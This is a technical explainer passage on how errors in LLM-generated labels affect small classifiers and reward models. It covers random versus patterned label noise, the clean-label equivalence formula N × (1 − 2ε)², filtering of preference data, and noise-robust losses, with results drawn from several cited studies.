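Machine labels tend to contain patterned errors. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the cost with a small model that reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as the department that should handle it. A language model had written and labelled 2,818 training messages. Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with wrong ones and measured accuracy on new messages:

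- With random wrong options, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 86.9% to 83.5%.
- With the wrong option that the clean models most often confused with the right one, such as "password" for a question about logging in, it fell by 7.4 points, to 79.4%.

With 10% random errors, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could be chance. Each result with noisy labels comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri worked out the likely confusions from the test messages, which may exaggerate the harm. But the likely confusions resemble real ones. When a second language model disagreed with the original label on a question with several options, it chose the predicted wrong option in 16 of 33 cases (48%), compared with about 27% expected from picking a wrong option at random.

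Models also differ in how readily they learn systematic errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning experiments that replaced some of the stored correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Training was fairly robust to these errors overall, but a Llama model learned the wrong answers to mathematics problems almost as fast as the right ones.

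### Fewer clean labels or more noisy ones

A developer who lowers the confidence threshold for accepting machine labels gets more labels, but also more errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many clean labels would be as useful for training as the noisy set.

For random errors on yes/no questions, there is a simple estimate. In 100 labels with 20% errors, the wrong labels cancel right ones and leave a net 60. The chance variation stays about as large as in 100 clean labels, roughly the square root of 100, or 10. The ratio of signal to variation is therefore 6, the same as for 36 clean labels. In general,

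worth in clean labels = N × (1 − 2ε)²

where N is the number of labels and ε the share that are wrong. Im and Li's theory gives the same dependence on ε, since the number of labels needed to keep a model accurate grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

Khan and Misri's results are close to this estimate, although most of their questions had more than two options. They calculated from their learning curve that 2,818 labels with 20% random errors did as well as about 1,098 clean ones, where the formula gives 1,014. For 1,413 such labels the figures were 481 and 509. The sizes they tested directly show the same trade:

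| Training labels | Errors added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 564 | None | 79.8% |
| 1,413 | 20%, random | 79.7% |
| 2,818 | 20%, likely confusions | 79.4% |
| 1,413 | None | 84.8% |
| 2,818 | 20%, random | 83.5% |

When the errors followed likely confusions, a fifth as many clean labels did as well.

The formula can also be applied to the model in the worked example, which was right on 98% of its 500 most confident labels, 95% of its top 800 and 88% of all 1,000:

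| Machine labels kept | Share wrong | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 461 |
| 800 | 5% | 648 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 578 |

Keeping only the first 800 labels is best. The last 200 are 60% accurate and would be worth only eight clean labels on their own, and mixing them in without marking them makes the other 800 less useful. If people label those 200 items with 75% accuracy instead, the whole set is worth 672 clean labels, only 24 more than the 800 alone.

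The formula assumes that errors are random and that all items are equally useful for training. But a threshold mostly excludes hard items, and a model trained without them may never learn to handle such cases. Systematic errors can also make a large set far less useful than the formula suggests.

Filtering experiments on preference data also suggest that fewer, cleaner labels are better. Zhang, Jing and colleagues produced a better language model by training on the easy-to-fit pairs, only half of the dataset, than by training on all of it. To filter during training, they had two reward models select pairs for each other. In every batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels best fit its own scores, typically 80% of the batch, and passes them to the other model to train on.

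The exchange matters because a single model that filters its own data tends to keep the labels that match its existing mistakes. With 40% of labels reversed, a model that filtered for itself reached 67.6% on RewardBench, compared with 74.4% for the pair and 64.4% with no filtering. The pair also did better when trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, at 77.6% against 66.5%, which suggests that many of those labels hurt training. Part of the gain comes from a separate step, sorting the preference pairs from easy to hard, which the unfiltered model did not have.

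A filter of this kind can't distinguish a wrong label from a minority opinion, and the researchers set the share of labels to drop knowing how many they had reversed. Other filters give less consistent results. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, found that the benefit of cleaning varied with the dataset, the model and the training method. It judged each method by the performance of the resulting model, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong.

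### When more machine labels stop helping

Adding labels reduces the error that comes from having too few examples, but it can't remove a bias in the labels. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025), the accuracy of small classifiers trained on labels from two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, stopped improving earlier than that of classifiers trained on gold labels.

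How much machine labels reduced performance depended on the task. On film reviews, classifiers trained on machine labels scored within a point of those trained on gold labels. On tweets sorted by whether they contained hate speech or merely offensive language, training on labels from the larger Qwen model lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 83.9%. The average F1 score across classes, which weights rare and common classes equally, fell from 75.2 to 56.5. Both Qwen and the classifiers trained on its labels did worst on the rare classes.

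Lu and Smith tried two ways to correct the labels. Replacing the labels on which Qwen was least certain with gold labels raised F1 on the tweets only to 61.4, and accuracy fell slightly. They got much better results by having Qwen label each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and using human labels wherever its answer changed. This brought accuracy to 89.2% and F1 to 74.1. Checking for changed answers caught mistakes that could not be found from the model's uncertainty, but it requires several machine labels for every text in addition to the human labels.

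Stronger models make fewer such errors, so machine labels can now give better results than a smaller set of human labels, as they did for the German filters trained on 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2. Fewer errors raise the limit on how well the filters can perform, but the filters would still learn any bias in GPT-5.2's labels.

### A loss that expects wrong labels

Developers can also keep every label and change the loss, the formula that sets the penalty for disagreeing with a label. The usual loss for a reward model is −ln P, where P is the model's Bradley–Terry probability that the answer marked as better wins. If P is 1%, the penalty is 4.6. A wrong label that contradicts the rest of what the model has learned therefore has a large effect on its scores.

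Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that a share η of labels is reversed at random. The chance of seeing the recorded label is then

(1 − η) × P + η × (1 − P)

and the penalty is the negative logarithm of this number. With η at 20%, a label that the model considers 1% likely costs only 1.6, because the formula allows for the label being one of the reversed ones. The pull on the scores fades as the model grows surer that the label is wrong. Labels on close pairs keep most of their influence.

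In the test of the loss, each reward model chose the best of 20 answers from a language model, and GPT-5 compared the chosen answer with the language model's normal answer. The table gives the share of comparisons that the chosen answer won, averaged over two language models and two datasets.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| 20% | 71.6% | 76.0% |
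| 40% | 61.5% | 70.0% |

The gain is largest where the errors match the assumption. A developer doesn't know η, but Wang and colleagues prove that setting it too high does no harm as long as it is below one half. Earlier corrections need a more accurate estimate. One such correction, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), subtracts the expected effect of the reversed labels and divides by 1 − 2η, so a poor estimate of η distorts every update.

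The proof also assumes that each pair has one answer that everybody would prefer if nobody made mistakes. Suppose 60% of people really prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With η set to 40%, the corrected loss treats every preference for B as a mistake and pushes the model towards certainty that A is better. The same happens at this setting for every pair on which at least 60% of labellers agree, so a developer who sets η high to be safe trains the model to ignore a good deal of real disagreement.

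The method also needs wrong labels to be the minority for every kind of pair. If labellers usually choose the wrong answer when it is shorter, the formula treats the correct labels for those pairs as the errors. Cho and colleagues included Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed to resist wrong labels, in their test with reversals that depend on length. With 20% of labels reversed at random, it scored 64.2%, ahead of ordinary DPO. With 20% reversed by length, it scored 49.2%, behind ordinary DPO, and with 40% it fell to 44.9%, worse than guessing. Their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking changes easily when the model changes slightly, did better but still fell from 66.8% to 58.3% with 20% reversed by length.

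*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses patterned errors by estimating the chance that each pair's label is reversed, based on features such as length. Its loss beat the others in tests where the reversals depended on such features. A developer would have to guess which features mislead real labellers, and could test the guess most directly with a small set of carefully checked labels.
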